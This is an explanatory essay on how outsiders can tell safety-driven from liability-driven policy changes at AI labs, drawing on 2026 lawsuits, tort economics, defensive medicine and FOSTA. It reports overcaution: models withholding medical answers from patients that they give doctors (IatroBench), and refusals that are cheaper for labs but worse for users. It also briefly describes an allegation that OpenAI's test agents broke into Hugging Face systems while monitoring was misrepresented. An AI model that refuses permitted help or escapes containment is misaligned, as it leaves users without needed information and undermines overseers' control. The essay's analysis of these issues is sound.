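# Safety Reasons and Liability Reasons: How Outsiders Can Judge Policy Changes at AI Labs

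## How AI labs publish rules for their models, and what they can be sued for

AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, publish rules for how their models should behave and revise those rules often. Some revisions come soon after a user's death, a lawsuit or a new law. The lab usually calls such a revision a safety improvement, and outsiders have to work out whether it protects users, protects the lab in court, or both.

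Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a lab changed a policy for safety or to limit its liability. In a hypothetical case, a family sues a lab, claiming that its chatbot's wrong answer about a drug dose killed a relative. A week later, the lab instructs the model to decline every question about doses and announces the change as a safety improvement. The change may make users safer, but it also reduces the risk of more lawsuits over wrong doses, so the lab had a reason to make it whether or not it helped anyone.

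### Three kinds of document

An instruction to decline dose questions would go into a behaviour policy, a published rule on how a model should respond. The best-known collection of such rules is the Model Spec, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, first published in 2024. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its counterpart a constitution. The Model Spec contains hard rules, which neither users nor the developers who build on the model can override, and defaults, which they can. A hospital that built a tool for its nurses could therefore switch off the refusal to answer dose questions, unless it was a hard rule, in which case the nurses would get no answer either.

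Publishing a rule does not by itself change a model. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it trains models to follow the Spec and tests them against it, and that it usually aims to write the Spec zero to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour. It also lists reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach contrary behaviour. It also can't cover every situation that users bring, and a model can apply what it learned to new situations in unintended ways. A revision to a behaviour policy is therefore good evidence of what a lab wants readers to expect, but weaker evidence of how its models will soon behave.

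ChatGPT combines its model with memory features, monitoring and enforcement, and OpenAI states that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product. The lab in the example could stop the dose answers with a separate filter, without retraining the model. It could also retrain the model without changing the published text.

A usage policy, by contrast, sets out what customers may do with a model. Suppose the lab had written that customers may not rely on the chatbot for medical dosing. The chatbot could go on naming doses as before, but the lab could now argue that an injured customer had broken the terms. Labs enforce these policies by watching for violations and closing accounts, which doesn't require training the model. A reader who mistakes a usage policy for a behaviour policy will wrongly think that a change in the terms is a change in the model.

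In a safety framework, a lab publishes its commitments on testing for and limiting catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. The commitments cover the lab's own conduct, mainly which safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. They affect whether and how a model goes on sale more than how it words an answer, so a framework would not include a rule about painkillers. California has required the largest developers to publish a framework since the start of 2026.

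Plaintiffs can cite any of these texts in court. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the state argues that a Florida court has jurisdiction over the company's nonprofit parent partly because the parent publishes the "Model Specifications" that govern ChatGPT.

### Where the legal exposure comes from

Legal exposure is the expected cost to a company of lawsuits, fines and regulatory action. A chatbot maker's exposure comes from several sources, which give it reasons to change its rules in different directions.

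Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. A plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a foreseeable injury. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed an unsafe product, tested it inadequately and failed to warn of its risks. In a product liability claim, the plaintiff has to show that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. Florida's claim of defective design relies on two tests: whether ChatGPT performs as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. Both kinds of claim require an injury that the plaintiff can trace to the chatbot, so they give a lab the most reason to change answers that could lead to death or hospitalization.

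A consumer-protection suit doesn't need an injured plaintiff, because the main question is whether the company misdescribed what it sells. Florida's courts define a deceptive act as a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The state's statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including violations by a company that should have known better. The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, and one maximum penalty per user would come to $10 billion for every million users. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, is seeking at least $2.035 billion under a similar law. He said in an interview for OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) that no specific incident in Oregon had led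 to the suit.

A lab can reduce this kind of legal exposure by making the product match its description or by making the description more modest. OpenAI cautions that its current models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. That caution accurately describes how training works, but it could also help OpenAI defend itself in a lawsuit, and the wording alone does not show which purpose its writers had in mind.

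States also use the same statutes to bring claims about children's data. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires the services it covers to get verifiable parental consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. Florida argues that OpenAI's alleged breaches of that act are an unfair practice under the state's own law.

US states also let only licensed people practise medicine, law and some other professions. It is unsettled whether a chatbot that tailors advice to one person is "practising". Because these laws restrict who may give advice, whether or not it is correct, a correct dose from an unlicensed source is as much of a problem as a wrong one. A lab worried about licensing would therefore want its model to send people to a professional even when the model's own answer would have been good.

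Newer statutes deal with chatbots and minors directly. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets injured users sue. Older laws on children's online safety can also apply to chatbots. Texas relies on one such law, the SCOPE Act, in its own suit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). When a statute requires a particular measure, a lab has little choice but to adopt it, whatever the lab thinks of its merits.

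### The 2026 lawsuits and the Meta settlement

Twelve states sued OpenAI between June and mid-November 2026. Florida filed on 1 June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed in their own state's courts. The eight coordinated their suits and used the same counsel, and large passages of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas followed on 23 October, California on 16 November and Oregon a day later.

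Private plaintiffs had been suing for longer. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025. Bernard and Hendrix count a dozen earlier complaints from one advocacy organisation, Tech Justice Law, and its co-counsel, plus four more on 14 October. A proposed class action over children's data had reached a federal court on 13 October. That makes at least seventeen private suits, and other lawyers may have brought more.

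Most of the states allege that OpenAI told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) instead concentrates on an episode in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California alleges that OpenAI had misled the public about how closely it monitored such tests and how securely it contained them. A lab can therefore be sued for misdescribing its testing and containment, which safety frameworks cover, as well as its chatbot's answers.

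These are allegations. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied to the October suits by saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

The states want court orders that would in effect revise OpenAI's policies. Texas is asking a court to make OpenAI bar minors from ChatGPT, submit new models to a court-appointed expert for approval, and stop the chatbot from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). The eight October states want court orders that change how ChatGPT works, along with penalties, damages and limits on the development of self-improving models (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). If a judge granted any of these orders, part of OpenAI's behaviour policy would have the force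 of law, and the company could no longer revise that part when it liked.

The states have a recent success to copy. On 26 August 2026, a coalition of 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, announced a settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They had accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use by children and of misleading families about the risks, and the trial had begun eight days earlier. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives the terms, which still needed a court's approval. Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years. Users under 18 would face a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either. An independent auditor would check compliance, and Meta could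 make no further misleading statements about its safety features. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, so some reports give a total of $18 billion. News From The States noted that Meta has not admitted wrongdoing.

All eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October had joined that agreement. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) points out that the restrictions would legally bind Meta instead of remaining company policy. That probably appealed to the states, because a company can always rewrite its own policy.

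Under the deal, Meta owes $12.19 billion for certain, and the full $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Meta still urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, arguing that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. This is a safety argument, but a company might also make it if it feared losing teenage users to its rivals and thought keeping them was worth another $4.9 billion. OpenAI has made a similar appeal for policies that cover the whole AI industry.

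### Motive, effect and justification

People who disagree about a revision are often answering different questions. They may be asking why the lab made the change, how it affects users, or whether the lab's stated reason supports it. These questions are fairly easy to separate in the dose case.

A policy change is liability-driven if the company would not have made it, or would have made it differently, without its legal exposure. Suppose the lab's pharmacists had spent months on a narrower rule, which let the model read back the instructions on a package, and the lawyers widened it to a total ban after the family sued. The ban would count as liability-driven even though some rule was coming anyway, because the lawsuit made it broader. This seems the right way to treat mixed motives, but it means that one can't infer from the label whether users gained or lost.

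The effect of a ban on answering dose questions depends on what people do when the model turns them away, whatever the lawyers wanted. Suppose the old model gave dangerously wrong answers to 50 of the 10,000 people who asked about a dose. If all 10,000 now ask a pharmacist and get the right answer, the ban prevents 50 dangerous errors. If they guess instead, and 100 of them guess dangerously wrong, the ban doubles the number of dangerous errors.

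Justification concerns the safety rationale, which is the lab's claim that a change reduces harm, along with any evidence it offers. The lab might publish its figure of 50 dangerous errors in 10,000 answers. Even if accurate, the figure could fail to support a ban, because it doesn't compare the model's answers with guessing. If all 50 errors concerned doses for small children, the figure would support a much narrower rule. The reason can be sound or poor regardless of whether the lab is sincere or cares only about the lawsuit.

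The same separation helps with a real dispute over the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual chats. Fortune reports that Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the protections did not work as intended. Oregon alleges that teenagers can easily bypass them, and that the product did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or self-harm. These criticisms concern the product's effect. Even if they are all correct, they don't show why OpenAI launched it, or that protecting teenagers is a bad reason to build a version that works.

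### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can read a lab's published texts, date each version, ask the model questions, and read court filings. They normally cannot see the lab's internal tests, drafts, or legal advice.

Texts and dates show what a lab changed in its published rules and when. Model outputs give some evidence of the effect, but someone who kept no record of the old answers may have nothing to compare once the lab retires the old model. Outsiders also cannot tell from a new refusal whether the lab retrained the model or added a filter. Nor do the outputs show what the person does after the refusal, which the dose example depended on.

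A lab's motive for changing a rule is the hardest thing for outsiders to determine. OpenAI says that its legal staff and many other departments contribute to the Model Spec, so lawyers' involvement in a revision is routine and proves little about motive. The lawyers' specific requests would be stronger evidence, but attorney-client privilege normally keeps them confidential, even during a lawsuit.

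Litigation does reveal some internal material. Florida's complaint quotes from the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which became public at a trial in May 2026. But a complaint contains only what one side chose to include, and much of it may be inference. Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes these claims but does not know them first-hand.

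Even a state with the power to demand documents may not get them. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. A settlement can also end disclosure early. In the Meta trial, jurors heard from the head of Instagram and from current and former employees who studied how teenagers use the company's tools. Insurance Journal reports that lawyers expected to call Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, but the parties settled in the second week.

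## The view that protecting the company also protects users

Outsiders may not always need to know a lab's motive. If a company reduces its legal exposure mainly by injuring fewer people, then a rule that its lawyers asked for will usually be one that users would have wanted anyway. Legal scholars have long argued that lawsuits work roughly this way, and OpenAI's published goals are compatible with the idea. The argument works well for injuries that a court can trace to the company and value correctly, but courts can't do both for many of the injuries that a chatbot could cause or prevent.

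### The economics of being sued

Negligence and product liability both belong to tort law, which lets injured people claim damages from whoever harmed them. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) names compensation and deterrence as tort law's two main goals. Deterrence is the relevant goal here because a company that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a financial reason to prevent them, even if its managers care only about money.

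A company could always do more to prevent injuries, so courts need some way to decide how much is enough. The best-known rule comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller punctured the barge's hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. But the bargee, who was employed to look after it, had gone ashore the day before, and nobody noticed the leak. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame.

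Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is liable if B < PL, that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the expected loss. In a harbour crowded with wartime traffic, Hand thought it fair to expect a bargee on board during daylight working hours. He did not require one around the clock, because a bargee must be free to leave the barge at times.

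As a hypothetical example of the formula, suppose a lab could check every dose its chatbot gives, at a cost of $1 million a year. Without the check, there is a 20% chance each year of a fatal error for which a court would award $10 million. The check would remove that chance. PL, the damages the lab can expect to pay per year without the check, is then $2 million, and B, the cost of the check, is $1 million. Adding the check would therefore save the lab money as well as save lives. If the check cost $3 million, the lab would do better financially to skip it and risk the lawsuit, and under Hand's formula it would not be negligent.

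Under strict liability, a company pays for the injuries it causes no matter how careful it was. *The AI Liability Puzzle* contrasts this with negligence, which encourages companies to take care up to the efficient level but lets those that do so ignore the injuries that remain. A strictly liable company has to pay for those injuries too, so it has to ask whether the activity is worth doing at all. The lab would have to consider whether its chatbot should discuss doses, as well as how carefully it should discuss them.

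Several scholars have applied this reasoning to AI developers. *Operational Agency* (2026) adapts Hand's formula so that B is the cost of measures such as content filters and human oversight. An AI system's own risk assessments could help a court estimate P, the probability of harm, and L, the size of the loss. The paper would count it as strong evidence of negligence if a developer had not attacked its own model to look for weaknesses. A lab that wanted a good defence in court would therefore test its models more thoroughly, which would also help users. But it might also be reluctant to write down its risk estimates, since a plaintiff could use them as evidence.

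In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil makes perhaps the fullest case for relying on liability. Weil's premise is that AI developers create risks that other people bear. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. Weil prefers strict liability to detailed regulation partly because labs understand their systems better than any agency does. A regulator can require known precautions, but a lab that expects to pay for every injury also has a reason to invent new ones. Weil adds that labs respond to the liability they expect, so legislators should settle the rules before injuries happen.

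Tort law already has this role to some extent. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it America's default way of governing the development of the most advanced AI. If Weil is right about its effects, the lawsuits of 2026 should make ChatGPT safer even if OpenAI responds purely out of self-interest.

### OpenAI's stated goals

OpenAI openly states its interest in legal protection. The 27 October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* lists three goals: to deploy models that empower developers and users, to prevent those models from causing serious harm, and to "Maintain OpenAI's license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". The same words appear in the 12 February 2025 version, six months before Adam Raine's parents sued, so the third goal was not a response to their case.

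One can read the third goal as a condition for the other two. A company that courts or legislators shut down can't empower anybody, and a company that keeps injuring its users is likely to end up in court. On this reading, the goals usually support each other. But the Spec acknowledges, right after listing them, that they can sometimes conflict. It handles this through a chain of command, in which OpenAI's instructions outrank developers' and developers' outrank users'. This ranking determines whose instructions the model should follow, but readers can't learn from it how OpenAI weighs its own legal protection against a user's interests when it writes the instructions at the top.

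OpenAI's March 2026 post about the Spec shortens the third goal to "Maintain OpenAI's license to operate", without mentioning legal or reputational harm. This looks like ordinary abridgement rather than an attempt to drop an embarrassing phrase after a year of lawsuits. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the announcement of the February version, already used the short form on the day the Spec came out with the long one.

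The post also says that the goals should help resolve ambiguity about how to apply the Spec, though they are not direct instructions to the model. Legal protection could therefore matter in borderline cases. If it is unclear whether a question about a child's dose is a request for information or for medical advice, the third goal might be a reason to treat it as a request for medical advice.

Many people comment on the Spec, including OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff, but a broad group from different departments has to approve the final changes. People who think that protecting the company also protects users may find this reassuring, because a rule that only the lawyers liked would still need approval from the safety researchers. The post does not say whose view prevails when the two groups disagree.

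OpenAI says four things drive most updates to its Model Spec: public feedback, problems found during development and testing, changes to its behaviour and safety policies, and new capabilities or products. Litigation is not on the list, but this is weak evidence that lawsuits don't matter, because the list doesn't cover every update and its categories are broad. A lawsuit could lead OpenAI to change a safety policy and then the Spec, and that update would be counted as the result of a policy change.

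The October Spec leans towards answering questions about drug doses. It uses incorrect medication dosages as an example of an "execution error", where the model understands the task but gets it wrong. Its suggested remedies include avoiding factual mistakes, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds, and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. OpenAI also commits to giving ChatGPT's users easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to their safety. A lab with those commitments would need a good reason to refuse every question about doses, and its legal exposure could be one.

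### A case where refusing is cheaper and worse

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab is choosing between two policies on drug-dose questions, and that each would lead to some serious injuries over the next year, all equally bad. Under the first policy, the model refuses to answer. Two injuries can be traced to the company, perhaps because a saved chat shows someone describing an overdose and getting no help. Ten more people are injured after guessing a dose wrong, and they never mention the chatbot to anyone. Under the second policy, the model answers carefully but still makes mistakes. Four injuries can be traced to those mistakes, and three more can't.

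| Policy | Traceable injuries | Untraceable injuries | All injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Answer carefully | 4 | 3 | 7 |

A company that counts only the injuries it could have to pay for will refuse to answer, because refusing leads to two such injuries and answering carefully leads to four. Its users would be better off with careful answers, which lead to seven injuries in total instead of twelve. The company could still sincerely report that refusing had halved the number of injuries linked to its product.

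Raising damages by the same factor in every case would only give the company a stronger reason to refuse. Refusing saves it $2 million if each traceable injury costs it $1 million, and $20 million if each costs $10 million. This is because plaintiffs can trace four-sevenths of the injuries from answering but only a sixth of those from refusing. To make the company pay for all the injuries, a court would have to multiply damages by 1.75 in cases about answers and by 6 in cases about refusals, and it is unlikely to have the figures to work out those multipliers.

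Better tracing would help, even if it were imperfect. Suppose plaintiffs learned to trace a share *s* of the injuries they currently can't. The company would then pay for 2 + 10*s* injuries if it refused and 4 + 3*s* if it answered. Answering would be cheaper if *s* were more than two-sevenths, or about 29%.

Customers can also change the result, because they pay for chatbots that answer their questions and a lab loses money when its model refuses. At $1 million per traceable injury, this lab would answer if refusing cost it more than $2 million in lost business. The commercial motive favours users in this case, but it would not if the most profitable chatbot were one that kept teenagers talking past midnight.

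Hand's formula gives the right result in this example if one applies it fully. Refusing is a precaution, and its burden (B) includes the harm it does to other people, as Hand recognised when he worried about the bargee. A court that counted the extra untraceable injuries as part of B would not require the lab to refuse. But courts only decide the cases that someone brings, and the people who guessed wrong don't know that they might have a case.

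### Help that the company withholds

Protecting the company may not protect users when the company does harm by leaving something out, when nobody can trace the harm, or when damages are too high or too low. Omissions are probably the most important of these for medical questions. American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, so leaving a dose out of a chat response usually isn't an obvious basis for a lawsuit, as giving a wrong dose would be.

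Omissions make up a large part of the risk. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 31 models on 100 real requests for specialist advice and found that 76.6% of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test or a drug. Those models were advising doctors, who are more likely than patients to notice an omission.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models tell patients less than they tell doctors. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 medical scenarios and ran them on six models current in early 2026. The scenarios included 22 pairs in which a patient and a doctor ask about the same clinical problem. In one pair, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam (Xanax) for three years and has ten days of pills left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, and the patient can't find anyone to prescribe more. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose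 in all five graded answers, but gave one all five times when a psychiatrist asked.

Each time Claude refused the patient, it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. Gringras accepts in the reference answer that ten days is too short for a safe reduction, so this refusal was at least defensible. The overall pattern is harder to explain on medical grounds. When a doctor asked, the models took 82% of the recommended steps that safety training tends to discourage, compared with 69% when a patient asked. On the other recommended steps, the rates were nearly the same (73% and 71%). These figures exclude GPT-5.2, which often returned nothing to doctors.

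The estimate of how much the models withheld depends on which model graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 graded all of them, including its own, and found an average gap of 0.38 on a 0-to-4 scale of harm from omissions. The gap was 0.22 when the grader was a Google model that was not among the six. In the Google model's grades, most of the gap came from Meta's Llama 4, which also did badly with doctors, and Claude's own gap was close to zero. Gringras also chose the scenarios to create a conflict between caution and helpfulness, so they don't show how often patients run into the problem.

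Gringras compares the pattern to the way doctors protect themselves against lawsuits, but the experiment can't show that legal caution caused it. Training meant only to protect patients could produce the same answers, and so could a model's habit of matching the style of the question. Gringras predicted a larger gap in models with more safety training and did not find one, although five models are too few to be conclusive.

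*Defensive AI*, a separate legal article by Gringras, argues that withholding medical information may already expose companies to lawsuits. Someone who had no duty to help can take one on by starting to help, and is liable if careless help increases the danger. A chatbot that tells a woman with symptoms of a tumour that headaches are common may leave her worse off than silence would, because she stops worrying and doesn't see a doctor. A plaintiff could also argue that the chatbot is defective and point to a better design that already exists, since the same model gives doctors the full answer. The chat log could be used to show exactly what the chatbot told her.

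If courts accept this, refusing will no longer be the safe choice for companies, and their interests will move closer to those of their users. Gringras writes, "The rational exit is also the ethical one". But the argument is stronger against false reassurance than against a plain refusal. If a model declines to give a dose and refers the user to a pharmacist, it hasn't given her a reason to stop worrying. Most of the ten untraceable injuries in the example would still cost the company nothing.

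### Harms that nobody traces or values correctly

Some harms are too spread out for anyone to sue over. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a likely example from a randomised trial at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. For a month in 2025, the trial gave half of the patients who booked online with participating doctors access to a medical chatbot before their appointment. About 17% of those patients used it.

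The chatbot warned about drugs more often than about tests. It attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5% of the time. Patients' care shifted in the same direction. Offering the chatbot cut the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a base of roughly 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Total spending did not change measurably.

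Chen and colleagues think liability helps explain why chatbots are more cautious about recommending drugs than tests. A patient who takes a drug on a chatbot's advice and falls ill might sue the chatbot's developer, but the cost of an unnecessary scan falls on the patient and the health system. They also accept that the warnings protect users from acting on AI advice without consulting a doctor, so either motive would explain the caution about drugs. Six widely used models showed the same contrast when given the patients' opening messages, recommending tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions and drugs in 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues argue that medical evidence alone would not produce such a wide range for drugs, so developers' choices must matter. That seems right, but developers can make different choices for many reasons. A comparison of chatbots whose developers faced different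 degrees of legal exposure would be better evidence of motive, but the trial did not include one.

The caution may have done some good, whatever the developers' motive. Overprescribing is well documented in Chinese hospitals, and the chatbot reduced antibiotic prescriptions by 1.5 points. Patients offered it were also slightly less likely to return within two weeks, though this result was only marginally significant. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better off overall, because the chatbot may have prevented some needed prescriptions and led to some unnecessary tests.

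Other harms are too far removed from their causes for a court to hold anyone liable. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) describes a lab that publishes details of its model, which helps its rivals catch up. The leading labs might respond by taking less care, but a court could not hold the first lab responsible for an accident at another. Weil also doubts that AI-generated misinformation about an election would usually support a legal claim.

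Damages are also too low for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Weil proposes making up for this with extra damages after near misses. In his example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using such a system carried a 0.2% risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive another $20 million. Courts would have to change their practice, since they usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and are wary of awards that far exceed the actual harm.

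Penalties can also be too high. Florida's maximum penalties for deception could reach billions of dollars even if the chatbot injured nobody. A company facing such penalties might spend far more to avoid them than the harm would justify, or withdraw a useful feature from everyone.

### What doctors do when patients can sue

Defensive practice is conduct chosen to lower the risk of being sued, whether or not it helps the person served. Researchers have studied it mostly in medicine. The best-known survey is David Studdert and colleagues' *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, published in 2005. It covered 824 Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many lawsuits, including neurosurgery and obstetrics, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Most often this meant ordering tests or referring patients to other doctors,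 but 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complicated problems.

Surveys elsewhere have produced very different figures. *Defensive Medicine in Israel* reports that 60% of the specialists surveyed routinely practised defensively. A review of 27 studies, *The occurrence, types, reasons, and mitigation strategies of defensive medicine among physicians*, found rates from 6.7% among Dutch neurosurgeons to 99.8% among Iranian general practitioners. Differences in the law probably explain some of this variation, and differences in the survey questions must explain some too. Doctors who want limits on malpractice suits also have a reason to say that the suits distort their work.

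Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan avoided the problem in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996) by looking at what doctors did. They studied elderly Americans treated in hospital for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Some states had passed reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability, such as caps on damages, and others had not. They found that these reforms lowered medical spending on the patients by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

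In *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients who could sue over negligent care with patients who could not. Under the rules they studied, active-duty American service members could not sue over care in a military hospital. Relatives treated in the same hospital could sue, and everybody could sue a civilian hospital. The comparison was fairer because hospital closures on military bases pushed many patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They describe this evidence as suggestive.

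Nearly every doctor in the Pennsylvania survey admitted to practicing some defensive medicine, but it seems to account for only about a twentieth of spending in the settings where economists have measured it. The additional care brought no health benefit that the researchers could detect, which counts against the view that protecting the doctor protects the patient. These results don't show that malpractice law is useless. The military doctors still answered to their superiors and treated relatives who could sue, so they may have kept habits of care that would weaken if no patient could sue.

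### What websites did after FOSTA

Online platforms reacted more drastically to a change in their liability. Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 2018 Congress narrowed that protection with FOSTA, a law against online sex trafficking. The law allowed more lawsuits over trafficking and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

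Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its entire personals section within days of Congress passing the bill, saying it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services. People looking for ordinary dates lost the service, as did any traffickers who were using it.

For its 2021 report *Sex Trafficking: Online Platforms and Federal Prosecutions*, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed federal cases and interviewed officials who worked on them. It found that platforms in the commercial sex market, the law's main target, had moved overseas, which made it harder for investigators to gather tips and evidence. By March 2021 federal prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once. The whole shift can't be attributed to the statute, because the authorities had seized Backpage, the leading site for such advertisements, a few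 days before FOSTA became law. But Craigslist's decision is a clear case of a company removing a lawful service to protect itself.

### Is the fault in liability or in how it is set?

Defenders of liability can accept this evidence and reply that the rules were badly designed. A doctor who skips a necessary test may have to pay for the consequences, but the patient or an insurer pays for an unnecessary one, so doctors order too many. Under FOSTA, websites faced severe penalties over posts that earned them little and were hard to check, so it made sense for them to delete a whole category. On this view, legislators should keep liability but correct the incentives. Weil says that strict liability, "properly applied", would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits.

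The reply is a reasonable defence of tort law, but it doesn't show that the two aims coincide in practice, because labs respond to the law they actually face. Even Weil's version would leave part of the gap, since a company that pays for every injury its answers cause still gets no credit for the injuries they prevent. In the invented example, a lab that was strictly liable for all seven injuries from answering, but for only two from refusing, would refuse. Weil proposes subsidising benefits that a company can't capture, but nobody is offering subsidies for good advice about doses. *The AI Liability Puzzle* suggests adding the social value of AI to the burden in Hand's formula, so that a developer would be negligent only if PL exceeded B plus that value. This would protect some useful answers, but it would also excuse developers who failed to take some precautions they ought to have taken.

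Fear of lawsuits leads most doctors to do more, since they owe their patients a duty of care and can be liable for neglecting them. A chatbot company has no clear duty to answer, so the same fear would lead it to make its model say less, much as the Pennsylvania doctors gave up risky procedures. The size of the effect in hospitals is therefore a poor guide to its size in chatbots. A doctor also makes these decisions one patient at a time, while a lab can change the answers millions of people receive by changing its model's training.

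The comparison with websites fails for a different reason. Craigslist handled text that other people wrote, while a lab shapes the text its own model produces. It can train the model to repeat the dose printed on a package but decline to calculate one for a baby. A lab therefore has less excuse than Craigslist for abandoning a whole subject, and it also has more to lose by doing so, because people pay for its answers.

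The legal treatment of that text is still uncertain. Gringras thinks Section 230 almost certainly does not cover it, because the speaker is the company, not a user. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) treats the question as open, but describes a preliminary ruling in which a court held Google responsible for its AI-written search summaries as its own statements. The court also rejected the argument that telling users to check the results removes Google's responsibility. If other courts agree, disclaimers will protect companies less, giving companies more reason to get the answers right.

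A different rule could have the opposite effect. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist with a law degree, warned in an article for Stanford that the more a company aligns a model's speech with its own preferences, the less likely it is to keep Section 230 immunity. If he is right, a lab could lose that immunity by training its model to be safer.

A lab most resembles Craigslist when it can't tell dangerous conversations from harmless ones. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues that companies are in this position with users in distress, and predicts that they will direct everyone to a crisis hotline or refuse to discuss mental health at all.

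## The view that a policy is for show until practice follows it

A company worried about lawsuits might change what it publishes without changing what it does, though the argument that liability protects users assumes that its behaviour will change. Sociologists have studied this kind of gap since the 1970s. They call it decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the goal that the practice should serve. People who apply the idea to AI labs treat a new behaviour policy as being for show until they see evidence that the lab acts on it. Outsiders can check for that evidence without guessing at anyone's motives. But a rule that lawyers wrote and that leaves users worse off can also pass this check.

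### Why organisations keep rules they don't follow

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, tried to explain why organisations have so many departments, programmes and written policies. Researchers had repeatedly found organisations that broke their own rules, left decisions unimplemented and ran evaluations too vague to control anything. The usual explanation, that formal structures coordinate the work, was therefore not enough to explain why those structures kept multiplying.

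Meyer and Rowan argue that laws, professions and public opinion create shared ideas about what a proper organisation should have, such as a safety department or a personnel office. They call these ideas "myths", meaning that people take them for granted whether or not anyone has shown that they work. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains trust and money, while one that leaves them out looks negligent and may pay more for insurance and in lawsuits. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which a building's owner needs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces it.

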